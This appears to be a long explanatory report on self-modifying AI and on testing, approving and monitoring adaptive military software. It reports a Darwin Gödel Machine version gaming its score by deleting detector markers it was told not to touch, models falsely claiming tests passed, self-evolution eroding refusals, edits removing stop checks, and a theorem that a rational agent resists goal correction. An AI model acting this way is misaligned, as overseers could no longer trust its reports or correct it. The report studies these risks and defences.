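Learning in use changes only the numbers in a program. A system that edits its own code may also be able to change the parts that people need in order to supervise it:

- Learning code: if this changes, engineers no longer know how the system will respond to new data.
- Scoring code: after a change here, the system judges its later changes by a different standard.
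- Logging code: investigators may lose the record they would need to reconstruct an incident.
- Stop code: an operator's command to stop may no longer have any effect.

A system that rewrites its own code can accidentally remove the means of stopping it. Suppose a program checks for a stop command 100 times a second, then deletes that check to save computing time. If none of the tests sends a stop command, the faster program passes them all.

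### One cycle of self-modification

Most self-modifying systems repeat the same steps:

1. Propose: the system writes a changed version of its code.
2. Test: it runs the new version and scores it by the adaptation criterion, such as the share of test tasks solved.
3. Keep or discard: it stores the new version or throws it away, depending on the result.
4. Repeat: it picks a stored version and changes that one.

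Genetic programming also follows this cycle, using crossover and mutation to change the code. Newer systems use a language model, which can write a whole new function for a stated purpose.

A person could approve a change before the test, by reading the code and deciding whether it is safe to run. Engineers usually rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can't affect anything outside. A person could also approve the change after the test, before the system builds further changes on the new version. Approval matters most just before a version starts doing real work. A reviewer who checks the code only then has the fewest versions to examine, but must understand many rounds of changes at once.

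### Changing only after a proof

The strictest version of this cycle replaces the test with a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. A typical goal for such a machine is to maximise

u = expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

where r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life.

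The machine starts with one part that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. Its designers also give it axioms describing the hardware, the rewards and costs, what they know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites, each paired with a possible proof. When it finds a valid proof that making a rewrite now leads to a higher u than leaving the program unchanged, the machine makes that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

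If the machine leaves its program as it is, it can still find a better rewrite later. Say it would collect a reward of 100 if it never changed, 105 if it made a certain rewrite now, and 110 if it kept searching and made a better one next week. The first rewrite beats never changing but not waiting, so the machine can't prove that rewriting now is better than leaving the program alone, and it keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

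Nobody approves the individual changes. People control the machine through the axioms and the reward, which they write before it starts. It can change its own goal, but only after proving that the new goal is better according to the old one. A proof based on a false axiom can justify a harmful change. If people wrongly assume in the axioms that the enemy never imitates a friendly radio signal, the machine could validly prove that it should stop checking for imitations.

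The machine will also never make some beneficial changes. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The benefit of some rewrites may be unprovable for this reason, and proofs for others may take too long to find.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly determine, for every program a supervisor might check, whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, from 1951, which covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

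No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever fire without authorisation. Suppose one existed. For any program P that has nothing to do with weapons, we could write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, fires without authorisation. The new program would break the rule exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that.

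The theorem applies equally to programs that people write, and engineers verify many of those. It leaves at least these options:

- The checker can be allowed to answer "don't know". A system that rejects every change its checker can't prove safe will lose some good changes, but it won't accept a bad one if the checker and the written rule are correct.
- Designers can restrict the language in which the system writes its changes. ALPHA's fuzzy rules, for instance, were simple enough for a model checker.
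- Some useful questions are about a program's text and not its behaviour. Whether an edit touches a particular file is easy to check every time.

The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ of them, so no one can try them all.

Self-modification makes verification harder mainly because somebody has to verify the system again after every change. Human programmers can also write code that is easy to verify, whereas a search that selects code only by its score won't favour such code.

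### AlphaEvolve

Most practical systems use trial and error instead of proof. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that pairs language models with automatic evaluators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary search in which a language model writes altered programs and the user normally supplies the evaluator that scores them.

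Matrix multiplication is a good example of what AlphaEvolve can do, because people had been looking for faster methods for decades. AlphaEvolve worked on 54 sizes of the problem. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result for 38 and improved on it for 14. For two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications and the previous best method took 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. Programmers can apply this method repeatedly to blocks of a large N × N matrix, so that the work grows roughly as N^2.792 instead of N^2.807. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms optimised by the system now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

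AlphaEvolve edits the program that a user gives it, not its own. As with any search that ends before fielding, people can examine the result before installing it. A mathematician, for example, can check a multiplication method with ordinary algebra. Most of the human work goes into the evaluator, which scores the candidate programs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts needed many months to discover hidden constraints and shape the scoring so that it led to valid solutions. An armed force that wanted new software to counter a new enemy tactic might not have that long.

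### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe their system that rewrites its own code by trial and error. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, so the system tests each new version on programming tasks. The system consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains the model's instructions, its tools for reading and editing files, and the sequence of steps it follows. The system changes only this code and leaves the language model as it is.

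In each round, the system picks a version from an archive, favouring versions that score well and have few descendants. The chosen version reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version then attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. The system keeps it in the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. This turned out to be useful, because the ancestors of the best version included two that had scored worse than their own parents and would have been discarded if the system had kept only improvements.

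After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by current standards because the language model dates from 2024. The improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first version of the code solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the best version solved 59.5%. A human programmer might have made many of the changes, such as replacing a single piece of text instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

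No one approved individual changes while the cycle ran. Zhang and colleagues kept the system in a sandbox with time limits, monitored its changes, and recorded which version each new one came from. People could have approved each change, since the SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced about six new versions a day. But Thompson's circuit search produced far too many candidates for anyone to read.

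### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to work on a fault in the language model. Given very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, including false reports that all tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was only imitating tool use.

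Over 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. The detector then found nothing, although the problem had not been solved.

The agents could not see the detector while they edited their code. This helped, since agents gamed the score more often when they could see the scoring functions. But the detector relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit, so they could disable it without changing the detector itself. The problem was visible in the record of code changes but not in the score, which is a good reason to keep such a record and have somebody read it.

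### Improving the way a system improves itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its tools, but it followed a fixed procedure to look for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does a task and another that modifies the program, including itself. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model itself does not change.

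Over 80 rounds, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, a gain similar to the older system's. They also improved at tasks other than coding. Their accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%, against 63% for a system that people had built for this purpose. The 0% is misleading, because the first version didn't give its answers in the required format. When hyperagents had to write the scoring rule for training a simulated robot to raise its body as high as possible, the robots usually learned to jump. Robots trained with rules from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often just stood tall, much like Krcah's virtual creatures.

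Zhang and colleagues tested whether a system could get better at improving itself in general. They took hyperagents that had practised on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them 50 rounds to produce a program that grades mathematics solutions.

| What they transferred | Score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the part that does tasks | 0.10 |
| Only the part that makes modifications | 0.62 |
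| Both parts | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the part that makes modifications. It had added features such as a record of past scores and notes on what had worked, which are useful for almost any task. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier practice scored 0.64 and those without it 0.61. This difference could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence of self-accelerating improvement, which Zhang and colleagues state they have not shown. They warn that such systems could come to change faster than people can audit them.

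Other recent designs alter different steps of the cycle. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a version partly by how well its descendants perform. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, so there may be no pause in which a person could approve the change.

In November, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposed letting agents choose which changes to carry forward without testing them on tasks. The agents try various modifications, inspect the code and combine those that are compatible. They therefore have no task score to game during the search, but a supervisor also has no test results to check, so somebody would have to test the finished program separately.

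### When self-improvement makes agents less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens to safety when agents change themselves to become more capable. The agents changed in different ways, and most of the results were bad:

- Memory: an agent that stored lessons from past programming tasks went from refusing 99.4% of requests for harmful code to refusing 54.4%.
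- Workflow: a system that optimised the order of its own steps went from refusing 36.3% of such requests to refusing 5.6%.
- Tools: agents wrote tools for harmless tasks and then reused them where security mattered. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the cases.

The workflow result shows how this can happen even when no change is harmful in itself. The optimised system made three independent attempts at each task and chose among them, which is a sensible way to write better code. But it tended to choose more detailed answers, which are often more harmful when the request is harmful.

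Memory could change an agent's behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour soon deteriorated sharply. In another test, a medical agent given past cases to learn from advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without memory, the models made no such errors in these tests.

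Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The tests covered only a few designs and used 2025 models, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents. But the results suggest that locking a system's code may not be enough to control it, because the agent's stored notes changed its behaviour even though its code and parameters stayed the same.

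### Programs that were safe when tested

A system can also select unsafe code because its test results are out of date. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that must check for permission before acting. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them use fewer resources. One natural way to do this is to store the answer to a permission check and ask again only when the local permission record changes. This is safe until somebody introduces a way to withdraw permission at a higher level without changing the local record. The program can then keep acting after its permission has been withdrawn.

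In 72 runs, the researchers introduced such a change after four rounds of editing. The original, slower program remained correct in every run. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed the earlier tests. The researchers then varied which versions had to pass the new tests.

| Does the version being edited have to pass? | Does the version in use have to pass? | Unsafe programs in use at the end, out of 72 |
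|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 |
| Yes | No | 22 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |

The system needed to check the version in use, because when it checked only the version it was editing, it could produce a correct program and still keep running the unsafe one. Separate tests with new combinations of events found two unsafe programs in the third row, which the checks had missed because they did not cover those combinations.

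A second study used components of existing self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old score, although the archive contained a correct one every time. Recalculating the scores fixed this on the original tests.

Zhang and colleagues also examined what a system should do when every new version fails. Many systems then keep the current version, even if it has just failed too. This happened in 14 cases with two of the editing models, and each time the unsafe program stayed in use. Returning to the original program restored safety every time. If no stored program passes, the remaining option is to pause. A weapon can usually hold fire, but flight-control software can't pause in mid-air, so it would need a simple backup that remains valid.

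Even with full checks and a return to an earlier valid version, the programs still cut their running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests. The experiments assumed that the tests and the first program were correct, but an armed force cannot take either for granted.

### Whether an agent would change its own goals

So far, the systems have altered how they pursue a goal that people set. A more capable system might also be able to change the goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when a perfectly rational agent would change its own goal. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug it can use to replace its goal with one that gives every situation the maximum value of 1.

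Suppose the agent can expect 0.5 per turn if it keeps playing properly, and each turn counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady value of x per turn is then worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x in total, so proper play is worth 5. If the agent replaces its goal, it no longer cares about chess and plays badly, which earns 0.1 per turn by the original goal. Its decision depends on how it calculates the value of the future:

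| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming its play won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current goal, allowing for how it will play afterwards | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and changing it, and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts that, with a different one, its future self would lose at chess. Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that an agent would not choose to modify its goal, but it assumed that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. The newer proof also covers cases where changing and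 not changing are equally good.

The realistic agent has a serious drawback, which is that it will resist if its designers try to correct a goal they specified wrongly, because the correction makes the future worse by its current goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the agent will tamper with the chessboard program so that it appears to have won.

Existing self-modifying systems don't reason about their goals in this way, so the theorem doesn't predict their behaviour. But a simple selection cycle can have the same flaw as the hedonistic agent. If each candidate scores itself with its own copy of the scoring code, a candidate whose copy gives higher scores will win. Designers can avoid this by scoring every candidate with code that the candidates cannot change.

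### Military software that repairs or adapts itself

Public military research on such systems has mostly been about computer security and maintenance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven computer systems had to find security flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch their own copies and exploit the flaws in their rivals' copies. No one approved the patches, because the rules excluded human help during the contest. Points also depended on whether the patched programs still worked, which discouraged deletions like GenProg's.

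DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used language models for a similar task. The finalists' systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of these and patched 43, again without human help during the scored round. They also found some flaws that nobody had planted. In ordinary use, the human maintainers of such software decide whether to accept a patch. In both contests, the systems repaired other programs and did not rewrite themselves.

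BRASS, a DARPA programme that began in 2015, aimed to keep software usable for more than a hundred years. Programs often stop working when the hardware or other software they depend on changes, and programmers have to adapt them by hand. BRASS sought to automate much of this work. This is closer to self-modification, but the aim was to preserve what a program does rather than find new behaviour. An armed force could still test the adapted version and require approval before installing it.

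HACMS, another DARPA project, generated secure code for drones and other vehicles from mathematical models. HACMS did not learn, but a 2016 article on the University of Oxford's politics blog raises a concern about combining such technology with a weapon that does. A weapon that learned in the field while generating and checking its own code might change its sub-goals and eventually its goals.

There is no good public evidence that any armed force has fielded a weapon that rewrites its own targeting code. Secret programmes may exist, but the published projects have other aims. The Pentagon's September 2026 guidance on AI-generated code would require a person to approve such changes first.

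The best argument for letting military software repair itself is speed. If an enemy is exploiting a flaw in a ship's network, a patch within minutes may be worth some risk, and the crew can restore the old version if the patch breaks something. The argument is much weaker for targeting code, because restoring the old version would not undo a strike.

### Protecting part of the code

One safeguard is to put the most important code where the system can't change it. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a fixed part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The main hyperagent experiments kept the scoring and the selection of versions fixed, partly for safety. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a self-modifying system that ran in isolated containers and couldn't access the network or write to the host computer's files. It warns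 that any use outside such conditions needs a new safety review.

In theory, protecting part of a system's code from modification can limit how much the system improves, because that part might be the one that most needs improving. Schmidhuber notes that his proof of optimality depends on all the software being modifiable for this reason. In practice the limitation seems acceptable so far, because both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents achieved their main gains with protected scoring and selection.

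How well protection works depends first on what enforces it. The instruction not to change the markers was only text, and one version changed them anyway. An operating system that blocks writes to certain files is a much stronger barrier, and memory that physically cannot be rewritten is stronger still. But file permissions help little if the system can obtain an administrator's rights by another route.

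Protection also has to cover everything the protected code relies on. A log is unreliable if editable code determines what goes into it, and a stop command that has to pass through an editable radio program may never reach the stop routine. The stop routine also has to act directly on the machine. If it only signals the main program to stop, it works only while that program still responds to the signal. A switch that cuts power to the firing circuit works no matter how the main program has changed.

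Finally, some person or office must be able to update the protected code, even though the system itself cannot. The permission tests in the 2026 experiments became inadequate when the rules for permission changed, and locking the tests would have kept them inadequate. But an enemy who obtained this access could change code that everyone else assumes is fixed.

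## Why test results expire, and how limits can be enforced during operation

Even if a system cannot alter its own stop routine, people need to know how the rest of it behaves. They learn this mostly from tests, and a test is evidence about one version under the conditions the testers created. When a system keeps changing, an armed force can test it again, approve certain changes beforehand, or enforce limits while it runs.

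### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a target recogniser makes no mistakes in 3,000 trials. It may still have a fault that shows up too rarely for the testers to have seen it. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. After 3,000 clean trials, statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After n clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n.

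| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 trials with one failure support only "below 0.16%".

Suppose developers release a new version every week, and testers can run only 500 trials a week. At best, they can show that each version fails less than 0.6% of the time. They could spend six weeks running 3,000 trials on one version, but by then the troops would be using a version several updates newer.

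The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which most test campaigns can't fully achieve. The 3,000 trials might consist of 30 flights, each with 100 approaches to the same vehicles in the same weather. If a fault depends on the weather, this is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers left out, so a test result can expire even if the system doesn't change.

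### When old evidence still counts

Testers don't always have to start again from zero after an update. A new version can fail only where the old one failed too, or where the two give different answers. So, for the same mix of inputs,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the versions differ

Engineers can measure the last term cheaply, by running both versions on recorded inputs and comparing the answers. They don't need labels for this. If the versions agree on all of 30,000 recordings, the share is probably below 0.01%, and the bound for the new version is 0.11%, almost as good as the old one. (Each of the two figures has a 5% chance of misleading the testers, so the sum is a little less certain than either.)

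If the versions differ on 600 of the 30,000 recordings, or 2%, the bound rises to about 2.1%, which is worse than 500 fresh trials would give. But people can then label just those 600. If the new version is wrong on 15 of them, the update has added roughly 0.05% to the failure rate, rather than 2%.

Each new version should be compared with the version that went through the full test. If each of 50 weekly updates differs from the one before on only 0.1% of inputs, the last could differ from the tested version on 5%, even though every update looked harmless.

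This method works best for a recogniser, whose answers do not affect the next picture. When a controller flying an aircraft gives a command that differs from the recorded one, the aircraft goes somewhere else and the recording no longer applies. Engineers then have to compare the versions in a simulator, despite its errors.

Statisticians can also give old trials less weight instead of discarding them. If they count each of 3,000 old trials as half a trial and add 500 new ones, they have the equivalent of 2,000 trials, which gives a bound of 0.15%. But the factor of one half is a judgement, and a bad one if the update introduced a new kind of mistake.

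The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 requires approvers to use existing documentation when another service or agency has already cleared a test result or configuration, according to ExecutiveGov. This is meant to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat, and it saves time when the systems really are the same. Officials could use a measured rate of disagreement to check whether they are, and to decide whether a change is "material" enough for a new safety review.

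### Retesting after each change

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already requires any change to a weapon after its first operational tests to go through appropriate verification and testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, and must look for new operating states. An operating state is the system's current status, such as searching, tracking or attacking. Each new or revised state needs additional tests, and a change in how the system can move between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

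These rules suit hand-written software better than learned models. If programmers let a weapon go straight from searching to attacking, testers can see the change in its list of possible transitions. But retraining could make the recogniser mistake trucks for tanks without changing that list, because the weapon would still go from searching to tracking to attacking. The general duty to test any change still applies, but officials decide how much testing is "appropriate".

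The directive makes no exception for changes a system makes to itself. Read literally, it would require a test every time a model that learns in use adjusts itself, and the networks in NASA's F-15 adjusted their weights 80 times a second. An armed force could comply by storing the adjustments and installing them only after a test, but the system would then be undergoing ordinary retraining rather than learning in use.

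Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, compares the directive with its 2012 predecessor, whose drafting he led. The older text required testing and other measures to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will function as anticipated. The 2023 version added a rule that substantially modified weapons need fresh approval from senior officials, which Scharre considers particularly consequential. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this approval in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

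The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, but no new text appears to be public as of early December. U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a June letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the directive's review, so outsiders may find it hard to judge the effect of any new wording.

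Testing rules also need people to carry them out. The Pentagon's operational test office decides how much retesting the directive requires after a change. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. By contrast, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository for failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

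When a system's surroundings change but the system doesn't, its test results can expire, and an armed force that isn't monitoring the system won't know to order a retest. The directive therefore requires monitoring after a weapon is fielded. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials from three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small sample of more than 300.

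### Approving a range of changes in advance

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices whose software manufacturers want to retrain. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

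A comparable plan for a military target recogniser might contain these terms:

- Permitted: retraining on new images of target types that officials have already approved.
- Excluded: new target types, new sensors, and any change to the confidence level at which the weapon may attack.
- Test: the new version must find at least 95% of the targets in a set of pictures that the developers have never seen, and mistake no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target.
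- Withdrawal: units return to the previous version if errors in the field exceed a stated rate.

Reviewers do the slow work once, and each update then needs only the test. Such a plan could deal with the enemy who puts tyres on its tanks, because new pictures of an approved target fall within the permitted range. Directive 3000.09 seems to allow this. A modified weapon needs fresh senior approval only if the changes put it "outside the scope of what was previously approved", and officials could define that scope as a range of versions.

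The plan has to limit what the system does as well as what developers may change. Even under a rule that no parameter may move by more than 1%, a model with billions of parameters can behave very differently after a billion tiny changes. This is why the terms above include error rates.

Repeated use also weakens the test, as it does in a genetic search. If each inadequate version has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits 20 has a 64% chance of at least one passing. The reviewers can reduce this risk by limiting attempts and replacing the test pictures regularly, but someone has to label the new pictures.

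Medical software has two advantages over military systems. Patients don't try to deceive it, as an enemy might, and doctors often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, which gives the manufacturer an error rate from real use. An armed force may never learn what a destroyed vehicle was, so its withdrawal rule could fail to trigger. An advance plan looks more workable for a defensive system that shoots at incoming missiles, because crews can usually tell afterwards what they hit or missed.

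### Frozen and learning models in aviation

Aviation regulators distinguish frozen models from models that learn in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze by the time of approval. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)’s 2024 AI roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, because the agency expects the two to need different kinds of assurance.

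Regulators have at least tried out a procedure for frozen models. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes a joint project in which the FAA and Daedalean flight-tested a neural network that used a camera to detect runways from up to 5 kilometres away. Daedalean had developed the network in four stages: collecting the data, training the model, installing it and verifying it. The project found this procedure compatible with the FAA's rules. A model that kept learning in flight would return to the training stage after engineers had verified it, so their results would apply only to an earlier version.

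The FDA is more flexible in principle, since its plans can include changes that software makes automatically. In practice the difference is smaller, because both fields require someone to show in advance what the changed model will and won't do, and nobody has a general method for showing this when a model learns from unpredictable data.

### Monitor, switching rule and fallback

Run-time assurance doesn't require anyone to predict what the learned component will do. A separately verified monitor watches the system and replaces the component's output when the system is about to cross a safety limit. Run-time assurance also includes a rule for when to switch and a fallback that engineers have verified.

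Take an aircraft that a neural network is flying downwards at 100 metres per second, with a minimum altitude of 300 metres. The fallback pulls the aircraft up at 20 metres per second squared, so stopping the descent takes

100² / (2 × 20) = 250 metres

If the monitor waited until the aircraft reached 300 metres, the aircraft would descend to 50 metres before levelling off. The monitor therefore has to act while the fallback can still succeed. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft can lose another 10 metres between checks, so it has to switch to the fallback as soon as less than 260 metres remain above the minimum. At 200 metres per second, that margin rises to 1,020 metres.

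This calculation doesn't depend on the network, so the limit still holds if developers retrain the network, let it learn in flight or replace it with an evolved program, provided the new program can't alter the monitor. The 3/n problem doesn't arise for this one property, because the argument covers every possible command, not just the ones testers saw.

The argument relies on assumptions about the aircraft that can stop being true. A damaged wing or a heavier load may reduce the pull-up acceleration to 10 metres per second squared, and the aircraft then needs 500 metres instead of 250.

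Some military jets already carry such a system, although it supervises human pilots. An automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts the jet's flight path and compares it with the terrain. If the path would hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, which can save a pilot who has lost consciousness.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The best-known flights of learned controllers under this kind of protection used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how AI agents first flew it in December 2022. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost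 every day of testing.

That September, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Code that the team called "safety trips" defined the agents' permitted range of flight, helped them avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and restricted their use of weapons. Safety pilots in the cockpit could also disconnect the AI independently. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The agents also broke none of the training rules that protect pilots in mock combat.

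These results are good evidence that an armed force can test learned controllers safely in the air, but much weaker evidence about any particular controller. There were only 21 flights and the agents were reprogrammed almost daily, so no version can have flown very often. The programme's safety therefore rested mainly on the protections around the agents, which could stay the same while the agents changed. Neither account gives a figure for how often the safety trips intervened, which matters because a controller that triggered them constantly would be much less impressive than one that never did. Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military route for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems.

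Such tests can rest on assumptions that may not hold in wartime. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), an earlier safety analysis, examined plans for a neural network that flies in formation with another aircraft, with run-time assurance to prevent collisions. The plans called for a restricted flight range, rehearsal in simulation and a safety pilot ready to take over. They also excluded any adversary. In wartime, an adversary might jam the sensors that the run-time monitor relies on.

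Development has since moved to more ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and the engineers did not have to alter the jet's core software.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

In September 2024 another team used the X-62A to test the limits themselves. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that takes over gradually instead of all at once. Many times during a flight, it calculates what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback manoeuvre now, a level turn of 180 degrees. The smallest distance from any limit during that imagined turn gives the safety margin, h. The system then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

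command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the system begins to intervene. Suppose β is 1, the pilot wants to roll towards a forbidden area at 60 degrees per second, and the fallback would roll away from it at 20. At a margin of 3, the aircraft rolls towards the area at 56 degrees per second, so the pilot hardly notices the intervention. At a margin of 1, the rate falls to 31. At zero, the fallback has full control and the aircraft rolls away at 20.

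A human pilot flew all five flights, under instructions to try to break the limits. In one test he repeatedly tried to push through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In other tests he aimed at a virtual boundary on the map, sometimes while diving towards the floor and pulling hard on the stick. The system completed all 14 test points.

The forces on the aircraft briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls respond in more complicated ways than the equations assumed. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. In some tests it also lost speed quickly because the system didn't control airspeed.

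By the 3/n rule, 14 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 20%, so confidence in the system has to come from its mathematics. Singletary and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays within its limits whatever the pilot commands, but their proof assumes a simplified aircraft, with all its mass at one point and no wind. The flights are evidence that this simplification was accurate enough in the conditions flown.

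The proof applies to both human and AI pilots, although the flight tests used only a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had applied a related method to a neural network in simulation. The network's task was to keep a detailed model of the X-62A flying straight and level while another aircraft approached on a collision course.

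### What a monitor can measure

A run-time limit needs a quantity that sensors can measure with a known error, a way to predict how it will change, and a fallback that is safe at the moment the system switches to it. Altitude meets these conditions in normal flight. Time since launch does too, so a run-time limit can enforce the requirement in Directive 3000.09 that a weapon complete its engagements within a set period.

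A geographic boundary is almost as good. If the measured position can be wrong by up to 500 metres, engineers can move the boundary 500 metres inwards. But an enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals can make the error much larger, so the monitor needs a second source of position or must stop the system when its position is doubtful.

The fallback depends on the weapon. A loitering munition can often hold fire or fly to an empty area. A gun that protects a ship's crew has no such safe option, because holding fire lets an incoming missile through.

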